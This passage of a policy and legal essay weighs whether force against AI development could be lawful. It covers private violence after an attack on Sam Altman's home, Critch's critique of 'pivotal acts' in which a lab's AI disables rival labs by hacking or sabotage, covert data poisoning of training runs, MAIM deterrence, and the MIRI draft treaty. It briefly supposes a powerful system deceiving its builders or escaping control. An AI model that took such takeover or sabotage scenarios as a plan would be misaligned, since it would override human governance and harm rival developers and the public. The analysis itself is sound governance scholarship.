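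He also objects to people who quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he never used. That complaint is weaker, because an airstrike is a kind of bombing, but the paraphrase omits who would attack and when. He was writing about governments that had already agreed on a ban, and he has since said they should try diplomacy first.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old Texan with trying to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and a security guard on 10 April 2026 (Newsmax, *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home*, 2026). They allege he set fire to a gate at Altman's house and then threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and called for the killing of AI executives and investors (Thubron, *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*).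 The authorities are treating the attack as domestic terrorism (Henrys, *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Two days after the attack, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the property. Police arrested two people, but Thubron mentions no motive.

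Campaign groups quickly condemned the first attack. One of them, PauseAI, said the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted around 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

Some opponents of AI regulation argued that anyone who believes AI will kill everybody must logically approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky answers that a belief doesn't become false because somebody might use it to justify violence. He also argues that the belief gives no reason for violence, because violence could not stop AI.

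### Why private violence would not stop AI

A ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, because a data centre in Iceland could cause the same catastrophe as one in California. Closing a single site would not protect even the people who live next to it.

People and companies are also replaceable. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would fire and replace him. If a company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. No single researcher holds the missing idea, and if one died, another would find something similar a few months later.

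Nor would stopping a small part of the work prevent a corresponding part of the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence is ten years away and that the speed of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Losing 5 per cent of them would then delay it by about three months:

10 ÷ √0.95 ≈ 10.26 years

Even that assumes nobody replaces them. A commenter on the essay objects that a few months might be enough to pass a law or make a breakthrough in safety. This is a fair point about lawful local measures, such as a state's refusal to permit a data centre, but it is a weak argument for violence, which could also turn the public against the law that the delay was supposed to make possible.

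Yudkowsky says the statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. But these were mass campaigns to bring down a government or win territory, which is different from trying to regulate an industry. Movements may also turn violent because their cause is already harder to win.

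Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not work but put the chance that it backfires at only 40 per cent. Others suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. The statistics therefore support Yudkowsky less firmly than he suggests, but his argument about replaceable people and companies does not depend on them.

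Several readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long explaining why terrorism would fail when he could have said that it is wrong. Attempted murder would be wrong even if it delayed AI by a decade, and a movement that opposed it only on practical grounds would have to reconsider whenever the circumstances changed. Yudkowsky does not believe that good ends justify such means, but he stresses the practical argument because he is also writing for people who might think ordinary morality no longer applies when the world is about to end.

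### Fuller's test of law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gives a more exact account of what makes rules law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagines a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. For example, Rex decides each dispute as it comes up, keeps his rules secret, and punishes people for things they did before a rule existed. Fuller concludes that laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials should apply them as announced.

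Fuller's criteria describe how a ruler should rule, but not who has the right to rule. A well-organised gang could meet several of them, so the table adds a column for authority.

| Use of force | Public and prospective? | General? | Applied consistently? | Authority over the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private attack on a company | No | No | No | None |
| A laboratory's AI disables rivals | No | No, the laboratory exempts itself | There is no rule to apply | None |
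| Government acts without a statute | Usually not | Depends on the order | No, the government breaks its own rules | Some, but not for this act |
| Treaty enforced against a member | Yes, if the limits are clear | Yes on paper | Doubtful for great powers | The member's consent |
| Treaty enforced against a non-party | Yes, if there is a clear warning | Only if members obey the same limit | Doubtful | Disputed |

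A private attack meets none of these criteria. An attacker may announce a demand, but an executive who met it would still be at risk from the next attacker, who might demand something different.

### When a laboratory disables its rivals

Some people who worry about AI have hoped that the first laboratory to build a safe and very powerful system would use it to stop everyone else. They call this a "pivotal act". The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted a laboratory to shut down its competitors by hacking, sabotage or threats.

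Some argue that the first laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, must destroy its rivals' hardware. They reason that AGI could cause extinction and that, even if the first AGI were safe, another project would probably build an unsafe one later. Critch accepts these premises but not the conclusion, because a laboratory with AGI, or even with the surprising abilities that would come before it, could show influential outsiders what its system can do and help them regulate everyone.

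He also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Other laboratories would learn of it from departing staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. Recruits would have to be comfortable treating the rest of the world as an enemy. Once the team members had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anybody could intervene, and the system might be deceiving them.

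Critch would accept destroying hardware in some cases. He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to use them. A commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to act. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many institutions could bring about the change through smaller steps. This would be slower and harder to coordinate, but it would not require everyone to trust a single laboratory.

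The pivotal act is a harder case for Yudkowsky than the attack on Altman's home. His practical argument against private violence is that it cannot stop everyone, but a pivotal act would by definition stop every rival. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argued that somebody would have to carry one out. If the act could succeed, the main objection left is that it would be unlawful. The laboratory that carried it out would make a rule nobody had heard of, exempt itself and enforce the rule on people who could not appeal.

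The idea is also less far-fetched than it was in 2022. Yudkowsky considers Anthropic's Claude Mythos capable of harm on the scale of a state, because it can find critical security flaws in every operating system and web browser. A company with such a model could seriously damage its rivals, but it probably couldn't stop them permanently.

### When a government has no statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had passed no law that allowed this. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, and he gave the mills back.

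A president who sent agents to close a data centre without statutory authority would be in much the same position. The force would come from a known source, but the company could not have predicted it from any published rule. The company could at least go to court, which would be of little use to a laboratory disabled by a rival's AI. That protection depends on the president obeying the judges, as Truman did.

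Two months would be a long time to wait if a model were about to escape. For such cases, Congress could define an emergency power in advance, saying what evidence an official needs and how soon a judge must review the order. Companies would then know what might happen to them, and officials would have less reason to improvise.

Officials could also bypass Congress by stretching an old statute. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests asking the Energy Department to rule on whether an advanced model contains nuclear secrets. If it ruled that one did, the "born secret" rule might make frontier models state secrets without any new law. Officials could cite a statute, but nobody could have learned from reading it that it applied to chatbots, so companies would find its use about as hard to predict as if there were no statute.

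### When a treaty is enforced

Governments that join a treaty accept its limits and can read them beforehand. The MIRI draft does fairly well on this point because its thresholds are numbers. Its ban on research is much vaguer, and the Director-General's emergency power to change the training limits could make a legal run illegal halfway through. One solution would be to let inspectors stop such a run at once but punish only those who carried on after being told.

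The greater weakness is inconsistency. Yudkowsky says the force behind a ban would have to be "uniform and universal", but under his institute's draft, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. A smaller member could therefore face sanctions or worse for something that either country could do without penalty.

A country that hasn't joined a treaty hasn't accepted its limits. In a discussion of the TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that attacking countries whether or not they had signed "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Another replied that members of the Biological Weapons Convention might also act against an outsider that openly built such weapons, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. The reply may correctly predict what governments would do, but it doesn't show that the treaty authorizes them to do it.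 Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most agreements bind only their signatories, and he called a declared intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". Any authority for such a strike would have to come from outside the treaty, such as from the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

In the 2026 essay he imagines that North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China should then tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. Force after such a warning would be predictable, avoidable and from known sources, but the gang's force is too. The coalition could differ from the gang if its members obey the same limit they enforce. A country that had stopped its own large training runs would be asking North Korea to accept what it had already accepted, while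 one that kept training as it threatened others would look much more like the gang.

Yudkowsky argues for blunt warnings because wars have started when one side failed to foresee the other's response. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A commenter replies that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. If so, plainer words might not have helped, because Hitler had received the warning but did not believe it.

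### When the law is unjust or does nothing

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's criteria do not make a law good. He pointed out that poisoners also have principles for doing their work well, and nobody calls those principles a morality. Yudkowsky accepts that lawful force can be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of the harvest. A ban on AI training could therefore be lawful and still be wrong. Its supporters also have to prove that the danger is real and that preventing it justifies the harm a ban would do.

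Some laws are also written so broadly that officials can charge almost anyone. A Russian commenter on the essay says his country's laws on fraud and extremism are deliberately this broad. These laws fail both Fuller's test and Yudkowsky's, though a legislature passed them. A vague treaty ban on AI research could give governments like Russia's another charge to use against their critics. The commenter still thinks Russia might enforce an AI ban quite effectively. When its internet regulator failed to block the VPNs people use to evade censorship, the government ordered technology companies to block customers who used them, and the companies did.

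Another commenter asks what people should do if the law refuses to act, perhaps because AI companies have bought too much political influence. A third adds that governments sometimes break the rules while their opponents uphold them, and cites Parliament's war against Charles I in the 1640s. Governments can indeed act unlawfully. But Parliament, unlike a lone attacker, was an established institution with an army and wide support, and it appealed to laws that the king himself claimed to respect. If everyone could decide privately that the law had failed, the people quickest to use violence would in practice make that decision for everyone else.

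One reply in the discussion is that private violence against work that armies want to protect would be harder than winning the political argument. People who lose that argument have other options, including strikes, whistleblowing and open, peaceful disobedience in which they accept the penalty.

### Whether international law is reliable enough

Domestic law is predictable largely because the police are much stronger than almost anyone they arrest. No one has that advantage over the United States, China or Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and no foreign army came to Ukraine's defence. Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal conclude that an AI treaty would restrain only the governments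 that meant to keep it, and that secret state programmes would continue after careful developers had stopped.

The Soviet Union did something similar with biological weapons. It joined the convention banning them, which took effect in 1975, but ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff into the early 1990s. But that convention had no inspectors, while the MIRI draft would have many.

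The nuclear record is more encouraging. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped, as did alliances and cost. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and still tested a bomb, but not until 2006. A 21-year delay to superintelligence would be very valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control it. Yudkowsky adds that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

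Yudkowsky explains the nuclear agreements by self-interest: American and Soviet leaders both expected to suffer if a nuclear war broke out. Leaders do not yet see AI that way. Many think the first country to build superintelligence would win, so they have a stronger reason to cheat than they ever had to start a nuclear war. If he is right about the danger, they are mistaken, but they will act on what they believe. A government that thinks its rivals secretly want superintelligence too has little reason to believe that they would risk a war to prevent it.

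## Sabotage and military strikes under international law

A treaty cannot authorise an attack on a country that never joined it. A government that wanted to stop a foreign AI project by force would have to justify its actions under the general international law that binds every state, which allows some hacking but rarely allows bombing.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American specialists in military law, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. Force is lawful if the affected state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or if a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

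Authorisation by the UN Security Council is the safest legal basis for using force, but also the hardest to get. It takes nine of 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. A coalition of states cannot vote to authorise force instead, because the UN Charter lets regional bodies use force only with the Council's permission.

A state does not need permission from the UN Security Council to defend itself. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Read literally, those words would require a state to wait until it is attacked. Lawyers who reject that reading usually rely on a case from 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the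 American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Force against an imminent attack is called pre-emptive, and force against a threat that might appear later is called preventive. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide by the Czech law firm ARROWS, gives the usual view that states now accept pre-emptive self-defence but that preventive war has no valid basis in the UN Charter. The distinction is less firm in practice, because the International Court of Justice has never decided whether a state may strike first. The American and British governments have also argued that an attack can count as imminent when the defender is about to lose its last chance to stop it, even if the attack itself is some way off.

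This "last window" theory is the best legal argument for striking a data centre, because a rival that had finished training a superintelligence might be impossible to stop. But the theory still requires that an attack be coming, and a government that loses control of a superintelligence it built to cure cancer has not attacked anybody.

### Countermeasures and necessity

Some kinds of pressure need no special justification. A state may refuse to sell chips to another state or deny visas to its citizens, unless it has promised otherwise. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission set out two further doctrines that can excuse acts that would normally be illegal.

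A countermeasure is one state's breach of an obligation, meant to make another state stop breaching its own. If China joined an AI treaty and then trained a model above the limit, for example, the United States might suspend landing rights it had promised to Chinese airlines. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must be reversible as far as possible, and must not involve force. They are not available against a country that never accepted the limit, because that country has broken no rule.

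A state may plead necessity even if no one has done wrong. Breaking an obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. In 1967 Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside British waters, to burn oil that was drifting towards Cornwall, and no government protested.

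Hungary made the same plea in the 1990s, after abandoning a Danube dam project it had agreed on with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the environmental dangers were too uncertain, but said that even a distant peril could be "imminent" if it was certain to happen. For AI, the main obstacle is therefore expert disagreement about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, rather than how far off it is.

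Necessity fits an accidental catastrophe much better than self-defence does. But an airstrike would be hard to justify on this ground, because necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on aggression is the standard example.

### Hacking a training run

Suppose an American agency secretly corrupts a Chinese laboratory's training data, so that its model learns badly and the laboratory loses three months. Corn and Jensen examined this kind of operation and thought it unlikely to count as a use of force. States generally agree that a cyber operation is a use of force if its effects are comparable to a physical attack's, according to Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law*. Some states also include operations that stop computers from working without damaging them.

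Malware that shut off the cooling and ruined 10,000 chips would be much closer to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010. The worm made centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds while the control room's screens showed nothing unusual. Dawn reports that it destroyed more than 1,000 of them and set the nuclear programme back by a year. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but Corn and Jensen point out that no state has said so. The United States and Israel, the reported attackers, have not accepted responsibility, so neither has offered a legal justification that later governments could reuse.

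An operation below the level of force can still break the rule of non-intervention if it is coercive enough, which Corn and Jensen say depends on the intended outcome. An attacker who wants to dictate China's AI policy is probably intervening unlawfully, but one who only wants to waste a laboratory's time may not be. This makes secret sabotage easier to defend than sabotage that a government announces as a warning to stop.

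Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development amounts to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. The research would not usually be a wrongful act that justified countermeasures either. They conclude that the law would still permit some carefully designed sabotage because no rule forbids sabotage as such. That position is respectable in Washington, but France and the African Union would reject it because they treat far less intrusive hacking as a breach of sovereignty.

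Misjudging the threshold could be dangerous, because a target that regards the operation as an armed attack may claim the right to answer with missiles, as Lawfare's *Big Data and the Law of War* explains. The article also describes a gap in the rules that apply during war. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, data is not an "object", so the rules that protect civilian objects do not cover an operation that only destroys data. An army could apparently erase the weights of a civilian model without breaking those rules, as long as this caused no physical damage. Lawfare adds that a growing number of states and experts disagree with this view.

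### Seizing chips in transit

A country can seize smuggled chips in its own ports and airports under its customs law. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Warships may board a foreign ship without that state's consent in a few cases, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, but carrying computer chips is not one of them.

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the So San, a freighter flying no flag, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. Boarding the ship was lawful because it appeared to be stateless. But Yemen had bought the missiles, no rule prohibited the sale, and the United States let the delivery go ahead. A year later, officials in Italy were able to remove centrifuge parts bound for Libya from another ship, the BBC China, because its German owner agreed to divert it there.

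Chips also travel by air, which makes interception harder. A state can order a suspicious civilian plane in its airspace to land, but a 1984 amendment to the main aviation treaty forbids using weapons against civilian planes in flight. The practical places to seize chips are therefore the factories, warehouses and transit airports of countries that support the limits. A coalition that included Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia would seldom need to stop shipments at sea.

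Countermeasures add little legal justification for seizing the chips. Even if the buyer's government had broken a treaty, taking them from a Panamanian ship would also violate the rights of Panama, which had done nothing wrong.

### Bombing a data centre

An airstrike is clearly a use of force, so it is lawful only if the state where it takes place consents, the UN Security Council authorizes it, or it responds to an imminent armed attack. It must also comply with the law of war, which protects civilian buildings even when the attacker has good reason to fight.

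A data centre is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage, according to the legal scholar Kubo Mačák, cited in the Armenian report *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (MITK.AM, 2026). A site that runs an army's AI tools might qualify. The test is harder to meet for a company's training site whose model no army has used yet. An attacker could argue that the model was meant for military use, but would need evidence of that plan. If the attacker's fear was that the model would escape everyone's control, the model might have no military purpose.

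Data centres became targets in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026), by the British defence institute RUSI. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian state media said the American military was using AI hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. RUSI notes that Amazon does run an American military AI system, Maven, on its servers.

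The civilian effects were extensive. Several Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The data centres housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard to replace. The strikes also interrupted payments, navigation and food deliveries. MITK.AM reported that Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, said the strikes probably broke the law of war. Neither campaign was meant to prevent superintelligence, but both show how much ordinary life depends on data centres that a government might want to destroy for that reason. Striking a site used only for training would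 affect fewer bystanders than striking one that also served customers.

### Reactors, centrifuges and sanctions

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues cite all the cases below except Osirak, the only one the Security Council judged unlawful.

| Action | Legal basis claimed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Self-defence | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council |
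| The United States and Britain bomb Iraq, 1998 | Earlier Council resolutions | Russia and China reject the claim |
| UN sanctions on North Korea, 2006 | The Council's own powers | Binding on every UN member |
| Stuxnet, around 2010 | None, since nobody admitted it | No state calls it a use of force |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 | Self-defence, including defence of Israel | Sharp division, no Council condemnation |

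Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had been loaded with fuel. Israel argued that this was the last chance to destroy it without spreading radiation over Baghdad, an almost pure example of the "last window" theory. Twelve days later, in Resolution 487, the UN Security Council called the attack a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States voted in favour, but the Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

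It is less clear that the attack on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. AI developers could also continue in secret after an attack, particularly if they had backed up their model and needed fewer chips each year.

The legal case for attacking Iran in 2025 was just as weak, but governments were more tolerant. The board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, declared Iran in breach of its inspection duties on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined the strikes on 22 June and told the UN Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. Russia and China condemned the strikes, but Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. The legal scholar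 Marko Milanovic argued on the blog EJIL: Talk! that Israel's attack was illegal on the public evidence, because Iran was not about to launch a nuclear strike. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb.

The breach that the IAEA found did not make it lawful to bomb Iran. The same would be true under an AI treaty, since a member can violate a limit without attacking its neighbours. The strikes also damaged surveillance, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of its roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Early in 2026, the United States and Israel launched a much wider war that killed Iran's supreme leader. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the war as part of a pattern in which the United States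 treats the ban on force as optional.

The North Korean case supports a narrower claim than Scher and colleagues need. They cite Resolution 1718 to show that a state can leave a treaty and still face protective measures. But the UN Security Council, not the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, imposed the sanctions in that resolution, and it did not authorise force.

### Article XII clause by clause

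Article XII of the MIRI draft starts from Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. It lets any member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. This is a looser standard than the Caroline test, which requires an attack to be imminent, because the draft allows action when only the training is imminent.

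That evidence could be quite thin, given the draft's presumption that any training outside its rules is aimed at superintelligence. A member could claim authority to strike a site over a model much weaker than those already in use. A separate and far higher threshold for force would clearly improve the draft.

The last-resort clause requires sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before any Protective Action, except in emergencies. Scher and colleagues wrote a fast disputes procedure in the hope that other members would wait before acting. A suspected member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the emergency exception may apply in most cases, because the reason for acting at all is that superintelligence could arrive quickly. No one has to approve an action in advance, so a single member could decide that there was an emergency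 and attack.

The draft requires a state that acts to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and forbids it to seize territory or change a regime. These are good rules, and the first would have required the states that attacked Iran to say exactly what would satisfy them. But a state may delay its statement until "security permits", so a state running an operation like Stuxnet might never publish one. The draft also asks members to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter, since it forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive, regardless of mission requirements. The list of targets covers chips, facilities and "assets", and the draft should expressly exclude researchers from that last term.

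The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but because of the American and Chinese vetoes, only other members would face a real review.

Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate. This amounts to consenting in advance to being attacked. Such consent has precedents, though the draft doesn't cite them. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order, and Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974. Lawyers still dispute whether that treaty permitted force. Many also think that a state can withdraw its consent just before an attack, which would defeat the purpose of the clause.

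### Non-parties and states that withdraw

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, contains most of the rules on what a treaty can do. (The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.) Four of them cause trouble for Article XII:

- Article 34 says that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. A country outside the coalition cannot violate the training limits, and it keeps its full right to defend itself against a strike.
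- Article 52 makes a treaty void if threats of unlawful force brought it about. The coalition could use trade to press a reluctant country to join, but a signature obtained by threatening to bomb its data centres would be worthless.
- Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it.
- Article 44 says that in such a case nobody can save the rest of the treaty by cutting out the offending clause.

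The last point is the most serious because, if a court decided that Article XII authorised aggression, the chip registry and the inspections would lose their legal basis too. Supporters would answer that Article XII requires force to be necessary and proportionate and is written only to apply the right of self-defence. A court might accept that, but then the article would give members no new right to use force. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

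Scher and colleagues say they included the article for clarity, because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think similar treaties leave it implicit. They could keep most of the deterrence and avoid most of the legal risk by stating that nothing in the treaty permits force contrary to the Charter. The coalition could then ask the Security Council to make the limits binding on all states. The Council did something similar in 2004, when it ordered all states, in Resolution 1540, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. An American-Chinese coalition would hold two of the five vetoes and would need Russia, Britain and France not to use theirs.

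Withdrawal raises the same difficulty. Under Article XV, a member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. It remains exposed to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the removal duty goes beyond the precedents they found.

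The duty to remove the chips is legally sound, since the state is still a member during its notice period. If it refuses, the other members can take countermeasures. After the one-year notice period ends, the treaty no longer binds the state, and the coalition must again rely on the UN Charter. Physical safeguards would be more reliable than legal ones here. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, mutual kill switches, and data centres built in third countries that could confiscate them. Any of these could disable a departing member's AI without an airstrike, though great powers would be reluctant to accept them.

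### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might threaten sabotage without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from using AI to gain permanent dominance. Each would threaten to wreck the other's project, so neither would start one. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this situation may arise by default.

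The threats form a ladder, which a state would climb only as far as it had to.

| Step | Example | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing a laboratory's training plans | Tolerated, though the method may be unlawful |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts the training data | Disputed |
| Open cyberattack | Malware disables the power or cooling | Probably force if it causes physical damage |
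| Physical attack | A missile hits the data centre | Unlawful without an imminent armed attack or Council approval |

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the name MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The two are very different in law, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate, which can be self-defence, while a state under MAIM threatens to strike first. The Charter bans threats as well as force, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a bid for total dominance can itself be considered an act of war, and expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Norms may well change, but at present their claim is a proposal for new law, and Corn and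 Jensen's reading is closer to existing law.

MAIM can work only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to damage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see enough. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm, so states might miss an advance inside a laboratory until it was too late. They might also mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises the related risk of a premature attack based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself would create these dangers even without MAIM. They want states to reduce them by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. This is a fair answer, but it means that stable deterrence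 would need much of the monitoring that a treaty would.

Critics also say that nobody knows where the line is. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI draft, objected that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague lines, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone knows that blacking out a country is hostile, while a company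 that automates 95 per cent of its research may see that only as a gain in efficiency.

Even a clear threat might not deter. Rehman and colleagues note that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows when they are right. Let V be the value of succeeding, C the cost of the project, L any extra loss from being attacked, and p the chance that sabotage works. If stopping is worth nothing either way, trying pays whenever:

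p < (V − C) ÷ (V + L)

If success is worth 20 times the project's cost and sabotage destroys only the project, the saboteurs would need a better than 95 per cent chance of stopping a rival's project to deter it. If the attack also caused extra losses worth five times the cost, anything above 76 per cent would be enough. Greater losses make deterrence easier, but they also make the sabotage harder to justify as proportionate and more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

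*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, warns that better security for AI projects could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible. Missiles would then be the only credible threat left, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore ask states not to harden their projects too much. But developers need strong security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, and a rival's intelligence service could easily confuse this security with protection against sabotage.

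*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that it is also unclear how a government would respond to a strike on its AI industry. The response could depend heavily on whose territory was hit. Abuwasel mentions Stargate UAE, a five-gigawatt AI campus being built in Abu Dhabi under an American-Emirati partnership. If China bombed the campus to slow an American company, it would be using force against the UAE, and the United States would have to decide whether it had been attacked too.

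Some of MAIM's critics would rather reduce the fear of losing the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry able to withstand an attack, which would reduce the temptation to strike first, as submarines and hardened silos did in the Cold War. This would be lawful and would reassure a government that mainly feared a rival's advantage. It offers much less to a government that fears losing control of superintelligence, because outsiders could not shut down a data centre that can survive sabotage.

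## Searches and privacy under constitutional and human rights law

A government that joined an AI treaty would do most of its policing within its own borders. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to search for chips. The treaty would require the government to search, but the country's constitution and human rights commitments would determine where officials could search and whose permission they would need.

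### The legal proportionality test

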